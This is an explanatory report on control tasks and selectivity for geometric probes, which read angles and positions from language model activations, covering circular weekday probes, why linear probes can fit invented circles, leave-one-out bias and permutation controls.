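# Control tasks and selectivity for probes that read angles and positions on curves

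## What are control tasks and selectivity, and what does a geometric probe do?

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict some property of an input, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The network stays fixed. When the probe predicts the property well, researchers often conclude that the network represents it. A control task is a way to check that conclusion. Researchers train the same probe again on randomly assigned labels and compare the two scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that sort words into grammatical categories. Researchers now also train probes that predict a position on a shape, such as an angle on a circle for a weekday, a place on a helix for a number or a point on a sphere for a star.

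The check is needed because a probe can score well for two reasons. The network may have computed the property already, or it may only have preserved enough information for the probe to learn to compute it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post that accompanied the 2019 paper, compares the second case to a camera. An engineer can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's photographs, but this doesn't show that the camera recognises them. Similarly, if a network preserves everything about a sentence, a flexible enough probe can learn from its activations anything that a model could have learned from the sentence directly.

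Using a linear probe reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed pairs of hidden coordinates through a network with random weights and used a linear probe to recover them. They scored the probe by forward R², the share of the variance in the labels that it predicts from the activations. Once the random network was about 100 units wide, forward R² came close to its maximum of 1 and no longer distinguished the random network from a trained one.

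### Types, tokens and memorised labels

A type is a distinct item, such as a word, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. The sentence "On Monday she learned that the library closes every Monday" contains two tokens of the type "Monday". At every layer, the network holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The two activations for "Monday" differ because their contexts differ, but both usually contain enough information to identify the word, which can make a probe's results misleading.

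*Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a toy language to show how a probe can score well on a distinction the network never made. Linguists have sorted the language's words into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network has learned to mark each word with one of only two symbols, M or N, so it cannot be distinguishing all three parts of speech. If its activations contain only M and N, a probe will make errors, and those errors show that the network doesn't distinguish all three. But real activations also contain the word's identity, so a probe can learn each word's part of speech from its training labels and score well anyway.

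Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. They randomly assigned a tag to each word type in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every token of the type, whatever the context. If "Monday" was assigned the preposition tag, for example, every occurrence of "Monday" was labelled a preposition. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequency, so common tags stayed common. The control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but no network can have learned the assignments in advance, because they are random. A probe can succeed only by recovering the word's identity from the activation and memorising its label.

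The label has to hold for the whole type. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used a control with a fresh random label for every token, in a study of four forecasting models. Such labels carry nothing from the training tokens to the test tokens, so the control score stayed near chance at every point where the study placed a probe, and it would have done so for a probe of any size. The paper accordingly treats that score as a chance floor and fixes the probe's capacity by other means. (Capacity is the number of arbitrary label assignments a probe can fit.)

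Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

A probe can memorise labels only for types that appear in its training set, so its control accuracy is limited to the share of test tokens that belong to those types, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest. If 950 of 1,000 test tokens belong to types from the training set, control accuracy can exceed 95 per cent only through lucky guesses on the other 50. Researchers can also guard against memorisation by keeping some types out of training altogether. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, splits its data so that no word appears in both the training and the test set, which makes memorised word-to-label pairs useless at test time. Control accuracy on such a split would be at chance and would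 not measure the probe's capacity.

### What Hewitt and Liang found

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-made grammatical annotation. ELMo is now only of historical interest, but its results show how much two probes with the same accuracy can differ in selectivity. One probe was linear, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. In the table, the untrained network is ELMo with random weights above its word embeddings. The control scores in the last four rows were calculated by subtraction from the figures that Hewitt and Liang report.

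| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

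On layer 1, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control. Anyone who looked only at real-task accuracy would have picked the larger probe or thought the choice unimportant. The linear probe also learned much of the control task, predicting the arbitrary label correctly for 71% of test words.

The two probes' errors suggest how the larger one uses its extra capacity. It often tagged "Systems" in company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had marked a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. From reading through the errors by hand, Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the larger probe picked up two separate signals, a plural ending and a proper name, and combined them itself to produce the plural proper noun tag.

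Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that probes on layer 1 tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on layer 2, and the linear probe again put layer 1 ahead, by 0.6 points. In selectivity, layer 2 led by 5.4 points. Layer 1 is closer to the input words, so a probe there may have easier access to word identity and rely on it more. That would explain the higher accuracy even if layer 1 represents grammar no better than layer 2. Other explanations are possible, and according to the post, the figures reopen the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but do not settle it. With the larger probe, even the untrained network was more accurate than layer 2, by 97.1 to 97.0, and only the control scores distinguish the two.

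Hewitt and Liang built a second control task that is closer to the geometric case, because its answer is a position. It accompanies dependency edge prediction, in which a probe identifies the word that each word grammatically depends on. Sentences vary in length, so a random position fixed for each word type would often fall outside the sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last. A probe with a bilinear form (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control. The multilayer perceptron scored 92.3 and 93.0, for a selectivity of −0.7.

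Negative selectivity doesn't necessarily count against the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, through training and found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two properties of the grammatical tree, the length of a dependency and its depth. The control labels depend only on word identity, which is easy to read linearly from these models, while length and depth depend mostly on context and are harder to read. Even so, selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training, so the networks were learning something. On tasks about short word sequences, the same paper reports selectivity higher than the real probe's own score, which means the control score was below zero. This can happen with R², though not with accuracy, because R² is negative whenever a probe's predictions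 are worse than always answering with the average. Most geometric probes are scored with R² or something like it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still gives the same formula and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is somewhat too strong. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe succeeded by memorising a label for each word, but it doesn't make other explanations for the probe's success less likely.

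### The circular probe

A geometric probe outputs a position on a specified shape. The most common kind is the circular probe, which reads an angle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used one on the days of the week in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and their version is a good standard example.

In one experiment, researchers gave language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and recorded the activation at the day's name. Seven starting days and seven durations made 49 prompts. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, a probe trained to output that number directly would treat Sunday and Monday as six units apart, although they are neighbours. The target for each day is therefore a pair of numbers, (cos θ, sin θ), the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The angle is θ = 360° × (day number) / 7, which puts Tuesday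 at 51.4° and Sunday at 308.6°. The angle alone would not work as a target, because it also jumps at the end of the scale. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, describes the same problem in estimating how far a photograph has been turned. A model trained on the plain numbers treats 359° and 1° as 358 degrees apart, when they are two degrees apart. Nearby angles always have nearby coordinates, including those on either side of 0°.

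The probe is then a matrix P with two rows, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Fitting it means choosing the entries that make this sum, taken over all training activations x, as small as possible:

Σ ‖P x − (cos θ, sin θ)‖²

This is ordinary least-squares regression with two outputs. To avoid overfitting, Engels and colleagues first reduced each activation to its five leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, so their P had ten entries.

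For a new activation the probe returns two numbers, c and s, and these need not lie on the circle. The angle comes from the two-argument arctangent, θ̂ = atan2(s, c), which gives the direction from the centre of the circle to the point (c, s). The plain arctangent of s/c would not do, because it cannot distinguish a point from the one directly opposite. The last step is to measure the error the short way round:

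circular error = min(|θ̂ − θ|, 360° − |θ̂ − θ|)

The largest possible error is 180°, and a probe that answered with a random angle would be off by 90° on average.

Suppose, to keep the sums short, that an activation for "Monday" has only three components, (0.5, −1, 2), and that the fit has produced the rows (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for the cosine and (0.2, −0.1, −0.2) for the sine. Then

c = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

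s = 0.2 × 0.5 + (−0.1) × (−1) + (−0.2) × 2 = −0.2

and atan2(−0.2, 0.8) is −14°, which is the same direction as 346°. Monday's true angle is 0°. Simple subtraction gives an error of 346°, and the circular error is 14°. Neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, so Monday is still the nearest day and the probe has read it correctly.

The same example also shows why the choice of score matters. The target was (1, 0) and the output was (0.8, −0.2), so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With all seven days equally frequent, the targets have a total variance of exactly 1, so a probe that missed every target by this much would have an R² of 0.92. If the outputs shrank to a tenth of their size, this one would become (0.08, −0.02). Its circular error would still be 14°, but the squared error would rise to about 0.85 and R² would fall to 0.15. Least squares pulls its outputs towards the centre in this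 way when the signal is weak. Selectivity in degrees and selectivity in R² can therefore support different conclusions about the same probe. Because a lower score is better in degrees, selectivity in degrees is the control error minus the real error, the reverse of the order used for R².

Other papers use variants of the circular probe. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) adds a constant term to each output and fits a separate cosine and sine for every period from 1 to 150, to find the periods at which the activations for a sum repeat. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) read the day of the year with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The probe in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) moves each output onto the unit circle and then picks the closest of several fixed directions, one for each possible answer, so it predicts a category and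 can be scored by accuracy. On the last digit of numbers, it reached 84 per cent for one network that had learned addition and 11 per cent, near chance, for another.

### Other shapes

A line probe is the simplest geometric probe, a linear map to a single number such as a year.

A helix combines a line with circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe an integer with nine functions: its value, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They predict activations from these functions, rather than the reverse, and then invert the map to read a number's position on the helix.

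For a sphere, the linear map has three outputs. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) predicted the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. They left each object out of the fit when testing on it, and in the best cases the median error was between 12° and 21°.

A free nonlinear map can bend the activations before it outputs a position, so the activations don't need to have the shape already. *Convergent Evolution* also tries such maps, in the form of perceptrons with 64 hidden units.

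### What a circle claims

Part-of-speech tags have no inherent arrangement, so an analyst could renumber all 45 of them without changing the tagging task. A circle, however, is a finding about how the labels are arranged. For example, a claim that the weekdays form a circle in calendar order picks one of 360 possible orders for the seven days, if rotations and mirror images count as the same.

The claim that the days of the week lie on a circle is also a claim about distances. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their 21 pairs have only three distances between them: 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for days two apart and 1.95 for days three apart. Real activations roughly match this. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured angles of 44° to 60° between consecutive days in Llama-3.1-8B, where even spacing would give 51.4°. *Hypothesis-Driven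 Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) uses distances to test hypotheses about shape. The user states a hypothesis as a rule for the distance between any two labels, and the method scores how well a projection of the activations can reproduce those distances. Different shapes often get similar scores, so even a good fit may be only weak evidence for a circle over other shapes.

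Researchers disagree about whether positions between the days on the circle also carry meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, as expected if the angle represents time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. A circular probe outputs an angle for any activation, including one halfway between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the network uses that angle.

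There is very little data to test so large a claim. Hewitt and Liang's probes had to handle the vocabulary of a whole corpus, whereas the week has only seven word types. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) points out that holding one out for testing leaves six for the fit. More prompts add tokens but no new types. If a circular probe has spare capacity, it can make up a picture of the days evenly spaced around a ring in calendar order, much as a part-of-speech probe with spare capacity can make up a list of labels. The circular probe's targets already contained that order and spacing before the fit.

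## How can a linear probe draw a circle that is not there?

A linear probe can place the seven weekdays evenly around a circle, in calendar order and without error, even when the activations only distinguish the days from one another. The probe only needs enough dimensions, and language model activations have thousands.

The simplest case is an activation with seven numbers, one for each day of the week. Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on to Sunday. Every day is the same distance (√2) from every other, so the activations have no order. A probe can still have a matrix P whose columns are the seven days' targets, starting with (1, 0) for Monday and (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday. Multiplying P by a day's activation gives that day's column, so the seven outputs form a circle in calendar order. But P is only a lookup table with seven entries, and rearranging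 its columns would put the days around the circle in a different order.

### Why the fit can be exact

Real activations are less tidy, but the same thing happens whenever the mean activations of the types are affinely independent, which means that none of them lies in the flat space that passes through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, and four are if they don't lie in one plane. In general, k points need at least k − 1 dimensions to be independent, so the days of the week need six and the months need eleven. In a space with at least that many dimensions, points are usually independent, just as a fourth point placed at random in a room almost never lies exactly on the plane through the first three.

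The proof is textbook linear algebra. Call the mean activations μ₁, …, μₖ and the chosen target points t₁, …, tₖ. Draw an arrow from the first mean to each of the others. Affine independence means that none of these k − 1 arrows is a combination of the rest, and a linear map can send such arrows anywhere, each independently of the others. So some matrix P satisfies P(μᵢ − μ₁) = tᵢ − t₁ for every i. Add the constant b = t₁ − Pμ₁, and the probe's output for type i is

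Pμᵢ + b = P(μᵢ − μ₁) + t₁ = tᵢ

The proof never uses the positions of the targets. They could form a circle, a straight line or the letter W.

The circular probe of Engels and colleagues has no constant term b, but this matters little. The days' target positions are evenly spaced on a circle, so they average to (0, 0) if the days are equally frequent. If the analyst also subtracts the average activation before fitting, b would be zero anyway.

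### 360 possible weeks

The days of the week can be arranged in a circle in 6!/2 = 360 ways. Rotating the circle changes nothing, so Monday can be fixed at the top, which leaves 6! = 720 orders for the other six days. Each order has the same neighbours as its mirror image, so the two count as one circle. One of the 360 circles is the calendar order, and another is Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. If the seven mean activations are affinely independent, a linear probe can fit all 360 perfectly, so a perfect fit to the calendar order is no evidence for that order. Twelve months allow 11!/2 = 19,958,400 circles, and eleven dimensions are enough to fit any of them.

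In practice, researchers train probes on the activations of individual tokens, which scatter around the mean for their type, but with enough dimensions a probe can still fit its targets exactly. The weekday experiment of Engels and colleagues had 49 prompts, and 49 activations can be affinely independent in 48 dimensions or more. A probe on the full activations could then send all seven "Monday" activations to exactly the same point. Statisticians call this data piling. *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* (2022) describes the two-class case, where if there are more dimensions than training examples, the training data take exactly two values along some direction, one for each class. Seven tight clusters on a plot of training data may therefore come entirely from the fit.

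### Why new sentences don't help

Testing on new data is the usual protection against overfitting, but for weekdays the new data is often new sentences about the same seven days, which test very little. The probe has already learned where to put "Monday", so it will put a new sentence containing "Monday" in the right place if the activation is similar enough to those in training. When all seven days appear in training, Hewitt and Liang's ceiling on control accuracy is 100 per cent for any assignment of labels.

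A short calculation, done for this report, shows that an invented circle can easily pass such a test. It assumes that the seven mean activations are all a distance D apart, and that individual tokens scatter around their means with standard deviation s in every direction. Among the probes that fit the means exactly, the one with the smallest weights has two rows of length √7/D, so each output has a standard deviation of √7 × s/D. If s is a twentieth of D, this is 0.13, or about 7.6° around a circle of radius 1. The halfway point to the next day is 25.7° away, so almost every new sentence lands nearest to the right day. The result is the same for all 360 orders of the days, because reordering equidistant means does not change the size of the weights.

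*Double Data Piling* reports a related effect for two classes. Under its assumptions about how the data vary, independent test data can also pile up at two separate values as the number of dimensions grows and the number of training examples stays fixed.

### A day the probe has never seen

Leaving out a whole day is a much harder test, because the probe can't have memorised a position for it. If the means for the seven days form a regular heptagon in a flat plane, the other six days determine the map on that plane, and the probe places the missing day at the correct angle, with an error of 0°.

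What happens if the days have no order at all? The following derivation is also new here. Take seven equidistant mean activations and train a probe with a constant term on Tuesday to Sunday. In a high-dimensional space, many probes fit these six days exactly, and standard least-squares software returns the one with the smallest weights. That probe has weights only along directions in which the six training days differ. Monday is equally far from all six, so along those directions it sits exactly at their centre. The output for Monday is therefore the average of the six training targets. Since all seven targets add up to zero, the other six add up to minus Monday's target:

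output for Monday = (t_Tue + t_Wed + … + t_Sun) / 6 = −t_Mon / 6

Monday's target is (1, 0), so the output is about (−0.17, 0), which has an angle of 180°. Whichever day the researcher leaves out, the output points directly away from the right answer. The no-structure level for this test is therefore 180°, rather than the 90° expected from random guessing. The output misses the target by 7/6 of the circle's radius, so the squared error is 49/36 and the no-structure R² is 1 − 49/36 = −0.36. For twelve months, the output is −1/11 of the missing target, so the error is again 180° and R² is −0.19.

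Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe the general cause. If N labels have average μ, removing a label y leaves an average of (μN − y)/(N − 1), which is below μ when y is above it and above μ when y is below it. A model that predicts the average of its training labels therefore always lands on the opposite side of μ from the removed label. In their simulations with random data, penalised logistic regression had an average classification score of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. Removing one label barely changes the average of hundreds but changes the average of seven a lot.

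In *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, Kowalczyk and Chapelle study data sets on which most learning algorithms do well in training but systematically worse than random in testing. They call this anti-learning and treat it as a property of the data, distinct from overfitting. Seven equidistant days with circular targets show the same pattern.

Real activations will rarely give exactly 180°. The output in the no-structure case is only a sixth as long as a correct answer, so small irregularities in the activations can easily change its direction. If the irregularities are large enough, the angle becomes close to random and the average error approaches 90°. A held-out error of 110° could therefore come from a weak circle, or from irregular activations with no circle. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the no-structure level on the same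 activations.

The angle also says little about how large a circle is. Suppose each day's mean activation is the sum of two parts, a point on a true circle of radius a and a part unique to that day, of length b and at right angles to everything else. Write ρ for a²/b². Working through the same least-squares fit gives

output for the missing day = target × (14ρ − 1) / (14ρ + 6)

With no circle, ρ is 0 and the output is −1/6 of the target, as before. The output changes sign at ρ = 1/14, when the circle accounts for one thirteenth (about 8 per cent) of the variance between the days. The angle is wrong by 180° below that point and exactly right above it, so the held-out angle can detect a circle this small, at least when there is no noise. The length of the output is a better guide to the circle's size. When the two parts are equally large, the output's length is 0.65 of the full radius.

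Austin and colleagues correct the bias by removing a second training example, chosen to bring the average label back towards its overall value. For months, this means leaving out July when January is the test month. The other ten targets average to zero, so a probe that finds no structure outputs the centre of the circle. Noise then determines the angle, and the expected error is 90°. Days of the week have no exact opposites, so leaving out Thursday along with Monday only reduces the no-structure error for Monday from 180° to 103°.

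*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) uses a test of this kind with months. The researchers trained a probe on January, March, May, July, September and November, then plotted the other six months. The unseen months formed tight clusters around their prototypes, the vectors that stand for each month, and the researchers concluded that the probe had captured temporal structure rather than memorised its training months. Holding out whole months is much better than holding out sentences, but tight clusters are weak evidence for temporal structure. Occurrences of "February" would also stay together under many linear maps that do not reflect the order of the calendar. To support a claim about a circle, February would have to land between January and March.

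### How well a probe fits meaningless labels

When a probe has too few dimensions for an exact fit, it still fits part of any random labelling. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves how much to expect from linear regression. If the labels have no relation to the predictors and the noise is normally distributed, the average R² on the training data is

expected R² = p / (n − 1)

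for p independent predictors and n examples, as long as n − 1 is greater than p. (Soch counts the constant term as a predictor, so the formula there has p − 1 on top.) For example, a probe that reads 4,096 dimensions and trains on 5,000 activations with meaningless labels has an expected R² of 4,096/4,999, or 0.82. Once p reaches n − 1, the fit is exact and R² is 1.

When labels belong to types, it is easy to use the wrong n. Engels and colleagues used five principal components and 49 activations, but the activations have only seven distinct labels, each repeated seven times. If the activations for any one day nearly coincide, n is effectively 7 and the expected R² is 5/6, or 0.83, rather than the 5/48, or 0.10, that the formula gives for n = 49. Averaging R² over all 360 circular orders also gives exactly 5/6. Five components are one too few to guarantee a perfect circle, but they still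 allow a very good one. Engels and colleagues had other evidence for their circle and did not rely on the quality of this fit.

For yes-or-no labels, the corresponding result is a theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. It counts how many ways of dividing p points into two classes a linear classifier can reproduce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let C(p, N) be the number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can produce for p points in N dimensions, and add one more point. Every division of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) divisions have this property. This gives

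C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and repeating the step leads to

C(p, N) = 2 × [sum of the binomial coefficients (p − 1 choose i) for i = 0 to N − 1]

A linear classifier can divide p points in N dimensions into two classes in many ways if the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. According to *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019), the classifier can reproduce every possible division when p is at most N and exactly half of them when p is 2N. The share tends to zero as p grows further. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce half of all possible yes-or-no labellings of 8,192 such activations.

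Two years later, in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) solved a version of the problem that is closer to a geometric probe. He imagines an art judge who scores n paintings on d numerical attributes and ranks them by a weighted average. With at least n − 1 attributes, the judge can produce all n! rankings by changing the weights, so six attributes are enough to justify any ranking of seven paintings.

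The table applies both counts to seven points in general position, for a probe with a constant term. The last column is a new calculation of the average R² when a probe fits the seven points to a circle, taken over every possible order of the points.

| Dimensions | Yes-or-no labellings it can fit (of 128) | Orders along a line it can fit (of 5,040) | Average R² for a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 0.17 |
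| 2 | 44 | 42 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 84 | 352 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 114 | 1,512 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 126 | 3,600 | 0.83 |
| 6 or more | 128 | 5,040 | 1.00 |

A probe with three dimensions can fit two thirds of the yes-or-no labellings of seven points but only 7 per cent of their orders. Orders are harder to fit because they constrain every pair of points, while a yes-or-no label only requires each point to be on the correct side of a boundary. Exact positions on a circle are harder still. A geometric probe therefore has less capacity than a classifier with the same number of dimensions, but this advantage disappears at six dimensions, where a probe can fit any labels, order or positions for the seven points.

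### Plots made with labels and without them

Papers on circular representations often include a plot of the probe's outputs, with the days evenly spaced around a ring. Such a plot is a supervised projection, meaning that the directions it shows were chosen partly using the labels. Supervised projections have also caused trouble in chemistry and biology, where researchers use a method called PLS-DA to project measurements onto directions that separate labelled groups. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* tested the method on random points with random labels. When there were at least twice as many features as samples, it readily found a boundary that perfectly separated the two meaningless groups.

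Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, recommend replacing plots of the training data with cross-validated ones, in which each point comes from a model that did not train on it. For weekdays, the model would have to leave out all examples of the day being plotted, and even then the plot can mislead. In the no-structure case above, each left-out day lands at −1/6 of its target, so the seven outputs form a regular heptagon in calendar order. The heptagon is a sixth of the proper size and rotated by 180°, but a reader who saw it without a scale or the true positions would take it for a successful result.

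Unlike a probe, principal component analysis (PCA) picks directions by variance alone, without using the labels. If the seven days are equidistant points, they vary equally in all six of their dimensions, so small random differences in the data determine which two directions PCA shows. By symmetry, every circular order is then equally likely, and the days have a 1 in 360 chance of going round the centre in calendar order. A calendar ring in a PCA plot is therefore evidence of order in the data, but the same ring in a plot of a probe's training outputs may not be.

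One chance in 360 is less impressive if the analyst looked at many plots. Five components form ten pairs, so plotting every pair for 32 layers produces 320 plots. If the plots were independent, it would be unsurprising for one of them to show the days of the week in calendar order by chance. It would still be extremely unlikely for one to show the months in calendar order by chance, because twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders.

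Engels and colleagues had evidence of this kind for both. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the top two principal components of the activations at the day or month name showed a circle at many layers. The researchers also found rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of vectors. They grouped similar dictionary vectors without using day or month labels, then looked at what each group represented. They did select which components to show in the published plots, choosing those in which the ring was clearest, usually the second and third. The first component mostly reflected the overall strength of the activation, so the full shape is more like a cone than a circle.

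A linear probe's plot and a plot of the top two principal components can look very different for the same activations, as they did for the random network of Kutluozen and colleagues. Their probe recovered hidden coordinates that came from a flat square. At a width of 1,024 units, however, the top two principal components showed the square folded over on itself and accounted for only about 25 per cent of the variance. The probe had found a flat square by ignoring all the directions in which the activations were bent. After the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, the top two components showed the square correctly and accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variance.

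PCA can also miss a real circle. If the days differ mainly in some other respect, such as how often people write about them, the circle may lie in directions with little variance and not appear among the leading components. In their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) recommend using such plots to generate hypotheses, which still need a separate test.

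Engels and colleagues report one comparison that favours directions found without labels. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they fitted one circular probe to the leading principal components of the activations and another inside the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found. They used each probe to replace one day with another in the activations, then measured how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one. More negative scores mean a larger shift. At layer 8 the principal-component probe did slightly better, scoring −2.58 against −2.01. When they reused both probes at layer 6, the principal-component probe had almost no effect, at 0.03, while the autoencoder probe scored −2.32. Neighbouring layers usually represent things in similar ways, so the principal-component probe had probably picked up details peculiar to layer 8.

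## Which random labels make a fair comparison for an angle or a position?

A control for a geometric probe should keep everything about the real labels except the property under test. If the probe then scores higher on the real labels, nothing that the two sets of labels share can explain the difference. Hewitt and Liang's random tags had to address only one rival explanation, that the probe had memorised a list of words and labels. There are several for a probe that reads angles. For example, a circular probe for days of the week could succeed because it has memorised seven positions, or because Saturday resembles Sunday, even if the activations don't form a circle.

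| Control labels | What they keep | What they break | What a higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across tokens | How often each angle occurs | The link between type and angle | Success by chance |
| Permuted across types | One angle per type, and the spacing | The order round the circle | A lookup table, which fits any order equally well |
| A random angle for each type | One angle per type | The order and the spacing | A lookup table |
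| Permuted blocks of types | The order inside each block | The order of the blocks | Similarity between near neighbours only |
| Random smooth functions of the true position | Smoothness | The particular shape | A general tendency for nearby positions to have similar activations |

### Shuffling tokens is too easy to beat

With 100 training tokens for each of the seven equidistant days from the earlier example, which have no order, the probe learns a position for every day from the real labels and places new tokens correctly. Shuffling the 700 labels across the tokens gives "Monday" roughly 14 examples of every angle. Least squares can do no better than average them, and the average of 100 such points lies about a tenth of the radius from the centre, in an arbitrary direction. On new tokens with shuffled labels, the error averages 90°.

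The probe's error is 0° on the real labels and 90° on the token-shuffled labels, although the activations contain no circle. Any of the 359 wrong orders of the days would produce the same gap, so the comparison shows only that the activations identify the day. Permuting the positions across types correctly gives a difference of zero, because the probe memorises the permuted positions as easily as the real ones. Token shuffles are still worth running as a check for mistakes, because a probe that beats chance on them was probably trained on some of its test data.

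### Permuted types, random angles and blocks

Hewitt and Liang drew each word's tag independently, so the closest equivalent of their control is to draw an independent random angle for each type. But seven random angles usually bunch on one side of the circle, and their average lies about a third of the radius from the centre. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs that average direction gets a mean cosine of about 0.33, compared with 0 for evenly spaced labels. Random angles are therefore slightly easier than the real task for a reason unrelated to capacity. Permuting the real angles avoids this problem, but random angles are more useful when there are too few types to permute.

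Permuting blocks of labels controls for local similarity. January, February and December might have similar activations because people write about snow in all three, and a probe could exploit that without any representation of the year as a whole. A control for this divides the months into four seasons, keeps the order within each season and permutes the seasons. Four blocks have only six orders around a circle, including the real one, so the real order would score highest by chance one time in six. Six blocks of two months have 120 orders, which makes the test much stronger.

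Saturday is next to Sunday in 120 of the 360 circular orders of the days of the week, including the calendar order. If the activations only separated the weekend from the working week, the calendar order would tend to beat the 240 orders that split the weekend and would tie with the other 119 that don't. A researcher who suspects a weekend effect can compare the calendar order with those 119.

### Labels that change slowly

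Position in a text and time of year raise a different problem, which neuroscientists also face in recordings that last an hour or more. Two slowly changing quantities often rise and fall together by chance, and a standard significance test treats every time point as independent evidence. In 2021 Guido Meijer reported that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency, because prices and firing rates both drift. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, explains that the study was a joke with a serious purpose.

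Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated the problem with ten neurons over 200 trials. Each neuron's rate drifted at random, with two large shifts per session on average. Harris then used linear regression to predict an unrelated variable from the ten rates. The relationship was significant by the usual test in all 1,000 simulations. The table gives the false positive rates of several methods for a variable that switched between two values and for one that drifted continuously.

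| Method | Switching variable (%) | Drifting variable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard significance test | 100 | 100 |
| Cross-validation on random trials | 100 | 100 |
| Cross-validation on blocks of consecutive trials | 54 | 92 |
| Training on earlier trials, testing on later ones | 1 | 61 |
| Linear shift test | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Cross-validation fails because a chance correlation between slowly changing quantities in the training trials usually continues into the test trials. The same can happen when a probe for token position is trained and tested on the same document. Topic and vocabulary drift through the text, so some combination of the thousands of activation dimensions will follow position closely.

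Harris's preferred remedy is the pseudosession, which requires a variable that the experimenter generated at random. The experimenter draws many new histories of the variable by the same random rule, refits the model to each, and compares the real score with the scores from these refits. This is essentially a control task for time series, and it kept false positives at the expected rate. Someone studying position could put a random amount of filler text before a passage, then redraw the filler lengths to make control labels. This would show that the activations depend on position, but not that they form a particular curve. For a date written out in the prompt, a pseudosession control would be no harder to beat than a token shuffle.

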